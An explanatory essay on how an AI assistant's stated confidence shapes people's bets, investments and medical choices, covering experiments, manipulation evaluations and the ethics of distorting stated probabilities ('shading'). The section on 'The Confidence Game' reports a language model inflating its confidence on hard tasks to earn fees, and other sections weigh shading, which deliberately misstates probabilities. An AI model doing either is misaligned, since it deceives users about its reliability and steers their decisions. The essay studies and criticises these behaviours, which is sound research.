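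A large response can be appropriate. If an adviser is calibrated and the user knows nothing else about the match, the ideal confidence response is 1. In this experiment the ideal is zero, because the true chance is 70% whatever the AI says. A single figure also doesn't describe the whole scale, because a change in stated confidence from 50% to 70% may affect people differently from a change from 70% to 90%, and a yes-or-no decision may not change until the number crosses the person's threshold. If an experiment uses words instead of percentages, researchers can first ask a separate group to put numbers on the words.

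Bets vary so much between people that small groups are of little use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people each group needs is about:

*n* = 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If stakes have a standard deviation of $3, the researchers would need about 565 people per group, or 2,260 across all four, to detect a difference of $0.50. Detecting a difference of $0.25 would take four times as many. Groups of 50 could reliably detect only differences of about $1.70 or more.

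Having each person play several rounds reduces the number of people needed, but less than one might expect, because people who bet heavily in one round tend to bet heavily in the others. If the correlation between a person's stakes in any two rounds is 0.5, averaging 15 rounds cuts the number from 565 to about 300. Showing the same person both levels of confidence would cut it much further, but would also change what the study measures. People who see an AI give 70% confidence for one match and 90% for another will treat the difference as information, and users of an assistant that always sounds sure have no such difference to go on.

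### What a bet does and does not reveal

Bets are not necessarily a more honest measure of confidence than ratings, even though people can say anything about how they feel. *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’* (Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark, 2014) shows this with a roulette experiment. Students each predicted 90 times whether a simulated wheel would stop on red or black. Two groups of 40 rated their confidence in each prediction on a nine-point scale, while a third group of 39 used a similar scale to bet between 10 and 90 pence.

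Bets rose as people kept losing. Each further loss in a row multiplied the odds of an above-average bet by 1.32. By that estimate, a player who was equally likely to bet high or low after one loss would bet high about 70% of the time after four in a row. Confidence did not rise with the length of a losing streak, and was generally higher after a win than after a loss. Studer and colleagues conclude that players bet more to win their money back, not because they thought a win was due. The comparison is between different people, and the analysis left out more than a quarter of them, mostly because they never varied their answers. Bets and confidence did both rise after a long run of one colour.

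This matters for any study of an overconfident AI, because its users lose more often than they expect. If they bet more to recover their losses, a researcher might think they trust the AI more. In the ten-cent betting game, confident errors had the opposite effect and made bets smaller. So stakes can rise or fall after a loss for reasons that have little to do with how sure the next tip sounds. The safest evidence comes from the rounds before anyone sees a result. Researchers should also measure confidence and stakes separately. Asking about confidence may change behaviour, as Marcoccia and colleagues suspected in the film quiz, so it would be worth leaving the question out for some participants.

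Limits on bets can also hide part of the effect of confident advice. Suppose two people want to bet $8 and $12 after a cautious tip, and $10 and $14 after a confident one, so their average rises by $2. With a $10 limit, the averages are $9 and $10, and the experiment records only half of that increase. The AEA RCT Registry's *Bettors' Curse* (2026) describes a planned experiment with the same limits. Its *Pre-Analysis Plan* uses a Tobit model, which treats a bet at the limit as "at least $10" and estimates what people would have bet without the limit. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people's preferred stakes vary. A bet of zero is also hard to interpret, since the person may dislike gambling or may expect the other side to win. The plain averages are still the right measure of what people lost in the game, so a good report would give both the averages and the Tobit estimates.

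Researchers could also adapt the experiment planned by Ralph-Christopher Bayer and Rubayat Sarwar of Adelaide University to study AI advice. Its 200 participants will bet on the draw of a card in 15 rounds, with $10 for each round. Everyone will see fair odds, and some people will also see a private hint about the card. The odds already take the hint into account, so it should make no difference to their bets, but the experimenters expect people to bet more when they have it. An AI version could replace the hint with a confident tip that adds no information beyond the odds on the screen. It should avoid a weakness in the original plan, in which the experimenters assign whole sessions to a condition but analyse the participants as independent. Something peculiar to a session, such as a rowdy group, could then look like an effect of the hint.

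Displaying the odds would also help to show why a confident tone raises stakes. If the 90% group is surer and bets more than the 70% group, its members may be betting more because they are surer, or because the tone makes the bet feel less risky. Checking whether the surest people bet the most would not settle this, because they may have been bolder from the start. The researchers need a further randomisation that changes people's confidence without changing the AI's words. For example, they could tell a random half of each group that favourites like this one win 70% of the time. If the AI's tone then stops affecting stakes, it was probably working through belief. If people accept the 70% and still bet more after a confident tip, lower felt risk is a likelier explanation.

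Researchers can estimate the stake response without knowing each person's attitude to risk, because random assignment spreads bold and cautious people evenly across large groups. But they need to know a person's attitude to risk to calculate that person's warranted stake, so the design includes rounds with known odds.

The hardest problem to solve in a laboratory is that participants are risking $10 from an experimenter rather than their pension. They may bet it freely because they can lose only what they were just given, or may follow the AI because checking its advice isn't worth the effort for so little money. Researchers could give a randomly chosen tenth of participants $100 a round and see whether the stake response, as a share of the money available, stays the same. Even $100 is far less than the sums people invest on a chatbot's advice.

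### Behaviour outside the laboratory

Field experiments can study decisions that would be too expensive to reproduce in a laboratory. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China and randomly offered some patients a chatbot to use before seeing the doctor. The chatbot attached warnings to most of its mentions of medicines, including 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

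Doctors' decisions changed in the same directions. The offer of a chatbot cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients who got the offer used the chatbot. If the offer affected only those patients, using the chatbot cut prescriptions by about 27 points and raised testing by about 16. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views.

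Grading the chatbot's answers would not have predicted this. The warning that antibiotics have side effects and the statement that a blood test might help are both accurate, but together they changed the care some patients received. It is less clear whether the change was good. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, and total spending stayed the same, but they cannot say how many of the missing prescriptions patients needed.

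The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of stated confidence. It varied access to the chatbot, and a warning about a medicine differs from a recommendation for a test in content as well as certainty. A follow-up could give every patient the chatbot and randomly vary only how firmly it recommends a test. Researchers could then use the hospital's records to measure the stake response in tests ordered instead of dollars.

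Other studies of everyday use rely more on what people report. Chen and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues showing that a large majority of users follow personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes are high. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a controlled study of how personalising a chatbot affects how receptive users are to its advice over repeated conversations. Such studies are valuable because a user's tenth conversation may affect them differently from the first, and most of the experiments on stakes last less than an hour.

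Brown, Grasley and Guido (2024), in *An Experimental Investigation of Mobile Sports Betting Consumption*, registered a two-month study of people who use popular betting apps. Researchers could give participants in a study like this an AI assistant and compare how much they bet after hearing its normal wording with how much they bet after hearing more cautious wording. No participant would hear more certainty than the assistant normally expresses.

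### What AI developers test

Some developers already measure what people do after talking to a model, mainly to find out whether someone could misuse it to manipulate people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people before the model's release. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position, while others read flashcards that argued for one side. The researchers measured changes in people's opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate money. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but not clearly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

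Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, extended this work to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Of these evaluations, their finance task comes closest to measuring a stake. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, talked to a model that argued for one of the funds, and divided the money again. They then got a $1 bonus, which they could keep or invest in the plan they had just chosen. People who had talked to the model were more likely to invest the bonus than people who had read flashcards instead. It made no significant difference whether the model was told to use manipulative tactics or only to argue for the fund without deceiving anyone.

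This is evidence that a conversation can make people more willing to put money behind a financial plan, but not that it makes them take too much risk. Some people backed a plan that the model had steered towards the safe fund. The researchers told participants that an invested bonus might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, investing would bring an average gain of 17%, and hardly anyone has reason to be cautious with a dollar. Participants learned afterwards that the investment never took place. The researchers also varied the model's instructions rather than how confident it sounded.

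Another of their results supports testing people directly. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it changed anyone's mind, much as exam scores did not predict how well patients used a chatbot. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not apply in another.

Many published safety results still come from tests without human users. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports content-safety results from automated evaluations. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the HealthBench tests grade the model's answers to health questions, the mental-health tests use simulated users, and the hallucination tests count factual errors. OpenAI also reports that Astra adds fewer excessive caveats than earlier models. This change could make users more confident in good answers or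 in bad ones, and none of these tests, though useful for measuring the model, would show which.

Interest in the subject has also been uneven. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe dangers. A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) listed harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses. Both categories concern models that someone uses to push people towards a chosen goal. An ordinary assistant that says "certainly" when it should say "probably" has no such goal, so it could pass a manipulation test that doesn't measure how its tone affects people.

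Developers could fill this gap by adapting the finance task. They could remove the instruction to promote a fund, vary only how sure the model sounds, and let people invest real money. A release test with 610 people, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect a difference of about 70 cents in the $10 betting game.

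## Should an assistant allow for what people do with its confidence?

An assistant can give an accurate probability and still leave its user with a bad stake. The argument that it should take this into account runs as follows:

1. People stake more when an assistant sounds surer.
2. The increase is larger than the evidence warrants.
3. The assistant can foresee this.
4. It can reduce the excess at an acceptable cost.
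5. So it should.

The conclusion also relies on the principle that advisers should prevent harm from their own words when they can do so with little effort. Most people would apply this to doctors. If a doctor knows that patients tend to skip any tablet described as optional, the doctor should choose a different word.

### Does the argument hold?

There is better evidence that people follow a more confident adviser more often than that they risk more on its advice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% and 80% in three groups, which adopted its advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time, respectively. Participants did not choose how much to risk. The gambling experiments that did offer this choice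 never varied how confident a real chatbot sounded, so the idea that people risk more when an AI sounds more confident is plausible but largely untested.

Whether the increase in risk-taking is larger than warranted depends on the assistant. If it says 90% when the true probability is 70%, it should say 70%, however users behave. The argument for allowing for users' behaviour adds something only if the assistant is already calibrated and people still stake too much. They often do, like the reckless players in Haghani and Dewey's coin game. But no adviser's tone caused those bets, so they are not examples of confident advice amplifying risk-taking.

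A defender of the argument could reply that people can go broke even when the assistant gives them accurate odds, and that it could have helped them. That is true, but it is a different argument, because the assistant would then be correcting people's general betting habits instead of its own influence on them. That is more intrusive and needs a stronger justification. The assistant would also have to decide who is taking the wrong amount of risk. Many savers hold too little in shares, and an assistant that discouraged all risk would make them worse off.

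An AI company with millions of conversations could probably learn how the average user responds to the word "certainly", but individuals are harder to predict. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) trained simple models to predict, from facts about a person and the text they had read, whether that person would feel more or less confident than the median about a share-price forecast. The models were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an assistant that relied on such predictions would misjudge about one user in three.

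Users may also object that how much they risk is their own business. One reply is that no wording is neutral. "The home side wins seven times in ten" and "you will lose this bet three times in ten" state the same fact but may lead to different bets, and the assistant has to choose one. This justifies considering the user's decision when choosing between true statements, but it doesn't justify saying something false.

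### Four policies and three users

Whether the downside is acceptable depends on what the assistant does. It could report only its probability. It could *shade* the probability, which means stating a different one so that people make better decisions. It could report its actual probability, along with what the user could lose and how much it would be sensible to risk. Or it could first ask about the user's circumstances, and decline to advise if it doesn't learn enough.

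These policies affect people differently. A gambler with $1,000 wants to bet on the home side, which has a 70% chance of winning at odds that imply 65%. The gambler treats every probability from the assistant as nine percentage points higher, and so bets $400 on hearing 70%. A saver should hold 52% in shares, by Merton's rule and the figures used earlier, but is so anxious that they hold only 13%. A patient has chest pain after a large meal. There is a 5% chance that the cause is dangerous, and going to hospital is worthwhile if that chance is above 2%, but the patient hears that the pain is probably harmless and stays at home.

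| Policy | Gambler | Saver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and stop | hears "70%", bets $400 | hears the true average and variability of returns, holds 13% | hears "95% likely to be harmless", stays at home |
| Shade | hears "61%", bets about $140 | hears that returns vary half as much as they do, holds 52% | hears "20% likely to be dangerous", goes to hospital |
| Add the downside and a stake | hears "70%, so you lose three times in ten; at this price, bet $140 at most" | hears what a bad year would cost at 52% in shares | hears "5% is high enough to go tonight" |
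| Ask or decline | "How much can you afford to lose?" | "When will you need the money?" | "Does the pain spread to your arm or jaw?" |

Some experimental evidence supports reporting the probability and stopping there. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports two large experiments in which people decided more accurately when they saw an AI's well-calibrated uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and how the uncertainty was displayed made little difference. But people who judge a question more accurately may still choose a bad stake, as all three of these users do.

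Shading fixes all three stakes in the table, provided the assistant knows exactly how each person will react. Suppose it also says "61%" to a gambler who takes numbers literally. That is below the 65% implied by the price, so this gambler declines a good bet. The overeager gambler's money grows by about 0.6% per bet instead of shrinking by 1.7%, while the literal gambler misses out on growth of 0.6%. On average, shading helps if more than about one user in five is overeager. If the literal gambler can also back the away side at a fair price, they will do so and lose money. Shading then helps on average only if more than two users in five are overeager.

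An assistant would find it hardest to adjust its stated confidence for the saver without causing trouble later. Telling the saver that the standard deviation of returns is 8%, when it is really 16%, would raise the portion of their savings they put in shares from 13% to 52%. If returns follow a normal distribution with the true standard deviation, shares should do at least 30% worse than the safe asset in about one year in 60. With the false one, the saver would expect this in about one year in 90,000. When such a year arrives, they may lose faith in the assistant and sell.

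Shading harms patients in a different way, because it also sends some to hospital who should have stayed at home. A threshold of 2% implies that going to hospital does 49 times as much good for someone in danger as it does harm to someone who is not. Sending 1,000 patients with a 5% risk therefore brings a net benefit of 1,500 units, where one unit is the harm of a needless visit. If the assistant multiplies every risk by four, it also sends patients whose true risk is 1%, which does a net harm of 500 units per 1,000 patients. The policy does good overall if there is more than one patient at 5% for every three at 1%, but an assistant that told patients the threshold would not have to send those at 1%.

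The attraction of keeping the probability true and adding advice about the decision is that the overeager gambler and the literal one can both follow "bet $140 at most". That amount is the full Kelly stake, which is too much for most people's level of caution, so it works better as a ceiling than as a target. The assistant could tell the saver that with 52% in shares, a 30% fall in the market would cost them about 16% of their savings.

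However, people may ignore the suggested stake, as many clients of the French robo-adviser did. A long list of dangers could also frighten the saver into holding even less in shares. No experiment described so far has compared giving people a probability alone with giving them the same probability and a suggested stake, although the football experiment could easily include a group given both.

Questions help most when the answers would change the advice. Someone who needs the money next year should not hold 52% in shares, and pain that spreads to the arm makes a heart attack more likely. If the assistant declines to answer, the gambler loses little by not betting, but the saver stays in cash and the patient stays at home, which are the mistakes the assistant was trying to prevent. Asking questions can also delay urgent care, so an assistant should tell a patient with warning signs to call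 an ambulance before it asks for details.

### The experiments behind shading

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) proposed shading in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They noticed that people make poor use of calibrated advice, and asked whether miscalibrated advice might help them more.

Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were, then saw the advice on the same scale and could move the pointer again. Greater confidence raised their pay if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong, so placing the pointer was also a kind of bet. The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

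The researchers used several thousand of these answers to train a model of how people respond to advice. It predicted whether a person would move the pointer at all, which happened about half the time, and then how far. They used this model to find the best version of the following formula for the displayed confidence:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*L* + β))

Here *L* is the natural logarithm of the odds that the AI's answer is right, according to its original confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula leaves that confidence unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and the adjusted confidence is never below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same. The formula that worked best in simulations raised the confidence of the advice a lot, especially when it had been low.

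The researchers then gave new participants either the original or the shaded advice. In the US, shaded advice led to more accurate answers in nearly all of the four tasks. Among 100 people in the UK, who did two of the tasks, it improved final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

Shading worked because people had been too reluctant to follow good advice. On their own they were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, while the advice was right 78% to 90%. With the original advice, people in the earlier group were still right only 74% to 77% of the time. Anything that pushed them towards the advice was likely to help, and the gains were larger in the tasks where the advice was better. The same push would do harm if the AI were less accurate than its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues also show mathematically that an AI should understate its confidence when people rely on it too much,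 as the gambler does.

In Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, Zou says that uncalibrated AI "ends up being more beneficial for the human user". But the paper itself says that the AI in the experiments can mislead people and that the method is not suitable for practical use. Participants also never learned whether individual answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the AI's confidence was exaggerated.

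In the city-photo experiment, by contrast, distorting the AI's confidence made its advice less helpful. Calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for overconfident advice and 6.5 for underconfident advice. The results may differ because Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the distortion to people's measured behaviour, while Li and colleagues set the AI's average confidence ten points too high or too low. If so, distorting confidence can help when someone has measured how people respond to a particular adviser on a particular task, but habitually overstating or understating it is likely to do harm.

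### Fitting the number to what the person already believes

An AI can also take account of its users without stating false probabilities. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) studied how an AI's confidence should fit the user's own. They started from their mathematical result that even a perfectly calibrated AI can leave a rational person unable to make the best decision every time.

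Suppose one pile of cards is 75% red and another is 45% red, and an AI says the chance of drawing a red card is 60% for each. The AI is calibrated, since 60% is the correct average across the two piles. But if the user has glimpsed some cards from each pile, and those from the 45% pile happened to look redder, the user will be more confident of drawing red from the pile where red is less likely. The AI's advice cannot correct this, because it gives the same figure for both piles.

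The researchers turned this into a card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. They won 12 pence for each right answer and lost 12 pence for each wrong one. The AI was calibrated for all the players in the main comparison. The researchers varied which cards players saw, so that one group's own confidence misled them in the way just described.

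When players' first guess was not the best one, the misled group corrected it less often than the other groups did, by at least 15 percentage points. The researchers then tried to repair the misled group's advice. They used data from 302 more players to make the AI's figures accurate at each level of the player's own confidence, not only on average. This improved players' final guesses by only about two percentage points, and there was only weak evidence of a gain for players whose first guess had been poor.

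The gain is small, but the method avoids the main objection to shading. The adjusted figure is more accurate than the original because it accounts for something the user knows. In the example, the AI would give about 45% to a user who felt sure of red and about 75% to one who did not. A chatbot could do something similar by asking users what they already think and why, but it would need a lot of data to learn how reliable their confidence was on each subject.

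Takayanagi and colleagues propose changing the user's confidence instead. In their study, 121 participants read short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over three days. They then saw an AI's prediction, labelled at random as 51% or 80% accurate. When the AI disagreed, people with below-median confidence in their own prediction accepted its answer 42% of the time, compared with 23% for the more confident.

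According to the paper's abstract, shaping people's confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%. This is a calculated upper limit, since the researchers did not try to change anyone's confidence after seeing how they performed. The figure also refers to how often people accepted advice, not how often they were right. When the AI was correct, for example, unsure people accepted its answer 41% of the time and confident people 28%, a relative difference of nearly half.

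To achieve these gains, someone would have to make people less confident in themselves when the AI was right and more confident when it was wrong. Anyone who could tell those cases apart could correct the AI instead. A cruder approach might still help, such as encouraging experts to trust themselves during market shocks that make the AI unreliable.

People felt surer after reading positive or negative versions of a summary than after reading a neutral version with the same facts, and Takayanagi and colleagues suggest rewriting the text to adjust readers' confidence. But this is much harder for users to notice than a probability that has been raised or lowered, which they can compare with results or with another adviser's figure.

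### Three objections to shading

The most obvious objection is that shading misleads people. A defender could answer that the overeager gambler already treats 70% as 79%, so saying 61% gives them a more accurate belief. This works only if that gambler alone uses the number, and only for that decision. The number is wrong if the gambler compares it with the bookmaker's price, passes it on to a friend or averages it with another forecast. The gambler would probably also object on finding out, which is a reasonable test of whether someone has been treated honestly.

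People may also learn to correct for the shading. If an assistant always subtracts nine points, regular users may learn to add nine back, and it would then have to subtract 18 to have the same effect. New users, who wouldn't know to add anything back, would be badly misinformed. Announcing the policy would help people adjust faster, so the shading would soon stop working unless the assistant kept it secret.

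People who learn that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated can also start to reject its good advice. In the city-photo experiment, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% with the underconfident one noticed the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether their AI was calibrated and showed them its results during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. But they also trusted its predictions less, although it was still right 70% of the time, and ignored more of its correct advice. Overall, they did no better than people who had not been told. Similarly, players in the betting game stayed wary long after the confident errors had stopped.

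Even if an assistant shaded its probabilities secretly, the differences between users would be a problem. The same "61%" could keep one gambler out of a bad bet and another out of a good one, and someone who is too bold with football may be too timid with a pension. Personalised shading would need a detailed model of each user's weaknesses, which would also be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them. Two people who asked the same question could also get different probabilities and find out by comparing answers.

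A user can solve part of this problem by asking for help. Someone who knows they bet too much could tell the assistant never to suggest a bet of more than $50, or to remind them of past losses before each bet. This would work better than giving them a false probability, and the assistant would not have to guess anything.

### The Confidence Game

Shading assumes an adviser that wants its users to make good decisions. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines one that gains whenever people rely on it. In the paper's model, a user can do a task personally or pay an AI agent to attempt it, for a fee that is less of a burden than the effort. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It keeps the fee even if it fails.

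Suppose the task is worth $100 to the user, doing it personally costs $60 of effort, and the agent charges $20. Delegating is worthwhile if:

chance of success > 1 − (60 − 20)/100 = 60%

The agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at easy tasks and a 30% chance at hard ones, so a user who got an honest report would know exactly when to delegate.

Such honesty cannot last if the agent cares only about fees. Suppose the user believes that every report is honest. If the agent says 90% and fails, the user blames bad luck, since honest agents who say 90% also fail one time in ten. The agent can therefore claim 90% on a hard task and earn an extra $20 without harming its reputation. This means honest reporting is not an *equilibrium*, the game theory term for a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

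Arghal and colleagues model users who do not know whether an agent is honest or strategic and learn about it over two rounds. A strategic agent always claims high confidence if its reputation is good enough to survive a failure. If one failure would ruin its reputation, an impatient agent still always does so, while a patient one exaggerates on only some of the hard tasks. Users learn about the agent's ability only when they delegate, so an agent can hide a likely failure by admitting low confidence and letting the user do the work.

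Exaggeration can continue because it doesn't necessarily stop people from delegating. In the example, the user should still accept a claim of 90% as long as at least half of such claims come from easy tasks. When exactly half do, the agent succeeds only 60% of the time.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success, so any exaggeration could not be an honest mistake. It claimed high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. If easy and hard tasks were equally common in the example, the model would succeed on about 68% of the tasks for which it claimed 90% confidence. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts. Even when the best strategy was to always claim high confidence, it did so on only 72% of hard tasks, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

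The model still exaggerated its confidence on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. In the game, this gap doubled. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, it was 29 percentage points more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones outside the game, but only 14 points more confident in the game. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

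Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of what they could have gained from an honest agent. Even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerates, 71% of that loss would remain, because someone who knows that 56% of hard tasks carry a false label still can't tell which ones. The experiment shows that training a model to assess its own limits will not be enough if it has an incentive to hide them. However, the calculations represent the user with a formula instead of studying real people, and the experiment gave the model an explicit incentive to seek fees, so it does not show that ordinary chatbots exaggerate for profit.

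### Who could be trusted to shade?

An assistant that adjusts its stated confidence for its users' benefit is hard to tell apart from one that exaggerates for a fee, because both state probabilities that differ from the ones they calculated. Outsiders with enough results can test whether an assistant is calibrated. But an assistant that adjusts its confidence to help users would fail that test even when it was working as intended, so a dishonest company could claim that its own assistant failed for the same reason.

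To be trusted to shade its stated confidence, an adviser would therefore have to earn the same whatever the user decides. A betting company does not, and neither does a financial adviser who charges a percentage of the money invested. Even an AI company that charges a flat subscription may gain from an assistant that sounds sure, if that brings users back. An assistant that places bets or sells financial products on commission would be much closer to the agent in the Confidence Game.

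Whoever shades the probabilities would also need to measure how their own users respond, keep a record of the unshaded probabilities for an independent auditor, and get users' consent. A hospital might meet these conditions for a tool that its own doctors use, because it can see what the doctors decide and what happens to the patients, and it bears some of the cost of both missed illnesses and needless tests. But it could instead tell the doctors the unshaded risk and the threshold for acting, as a cancer-referral tool can. Doctors could then question the threshold, which a shaded risk would hide.

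### What AI developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the damage from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose (OpenAI, 2025). Another is giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. Under this rule, the effect on users' behaviour helps decide whether the model states its uncertainty, but not how much uncertainty it states.

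The same version ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. This order makes sense for factual questions but is less helpful for a football match. If the home side wins, "certainly" ranks above "probably" even though it led the user to bet $250 too much.

The rules about uncertainty are also easy to override. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the authority of each rule in the February 2025 version. "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which a model can set aside because of context alone. A gambler who writes "just tell me who wins" might therefore get an answer with no mention of uncertainty. The rule against lying was stronger, and only an explicit instruction could override it. OpenAI says it makes as many rules as it can into guidelines to avoid being paternalistic.

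OpenAI's general approach also counts against shading. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one the company wants its models to pursue autonomously, partly because it values human autonomy. A model that altered the probabilities it gave to steer each user toward the decision it thought best would be pursuing a goal of that kind.

The guidance keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises. They also report that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Changes like these could lead many users to take larger or smaller risks.

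Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out shading more directly. Under it, Claude should avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may choose what to emphasise, so it could mention the three losses in ten before the seven wins, as long as the whole answer does not mislead. When a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should generally put the user's autonomy ahead of protecting them. It could therefore tell the gambler that $400 is too much, but should respect the decision to bet it.

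Such documents describe how companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its own document. They also contain much more about whether an answer is honest than about whether the amount someone risks because of it suits that person.

### What financial advisers must do

Financial rules known as *suitability* duties require advisers to consider what a customer has at stake. In the US, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that customer's best interest. The broker has to consider the investment's risks, rewards and costs, along with the customer's finances, goals, experience, time horizon and tolerance for risk. In the European Union, an adviser must find out about the client's knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses and attitude to risk, and may not recommend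 an investment without enough of this information.

A financial adviser who correctly says that shares will probably rise can still break the rules by recommending them to a client who needs the money in six months. Advisers also may not exaggerate for the client's own good, since European firms must give information that is fair, clear and not misleading. In terms of the four policies, regulators require advisers to ask about the client, tell the truth about the risks and recommend a suitable stake, or else make no recommendation.

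These duties apply to recommendations for a particular person and generally not to general information, and many chatbot answers fall near the line. Under the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's models were supposed to provide information without giving regulated advice. This may discourage a model from naming a suitable amount to risk, the part of the answer the anxious saver most needs. It could also leave users with the confident forecast but without the protection a human adviser would have to provide, which many young investors wrongly believe they have.

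A chatbot can do much of what suitability rules are meant to achieve without telling the saver what to buy. It could ask when they will need the money and whether they have expensive debts. It could then show that if the stock market fell 30%, they would lose 9% of their savings with 30% invested in shares, 15% with 50% invested, and 21% with 70% invested. It could also explain what returns they might give up over the years by holding fewer shares. The saver could then choose how much to invest based on the loss they could tolerate in a bad year, without having to rely on how sure the chatbot sounded.
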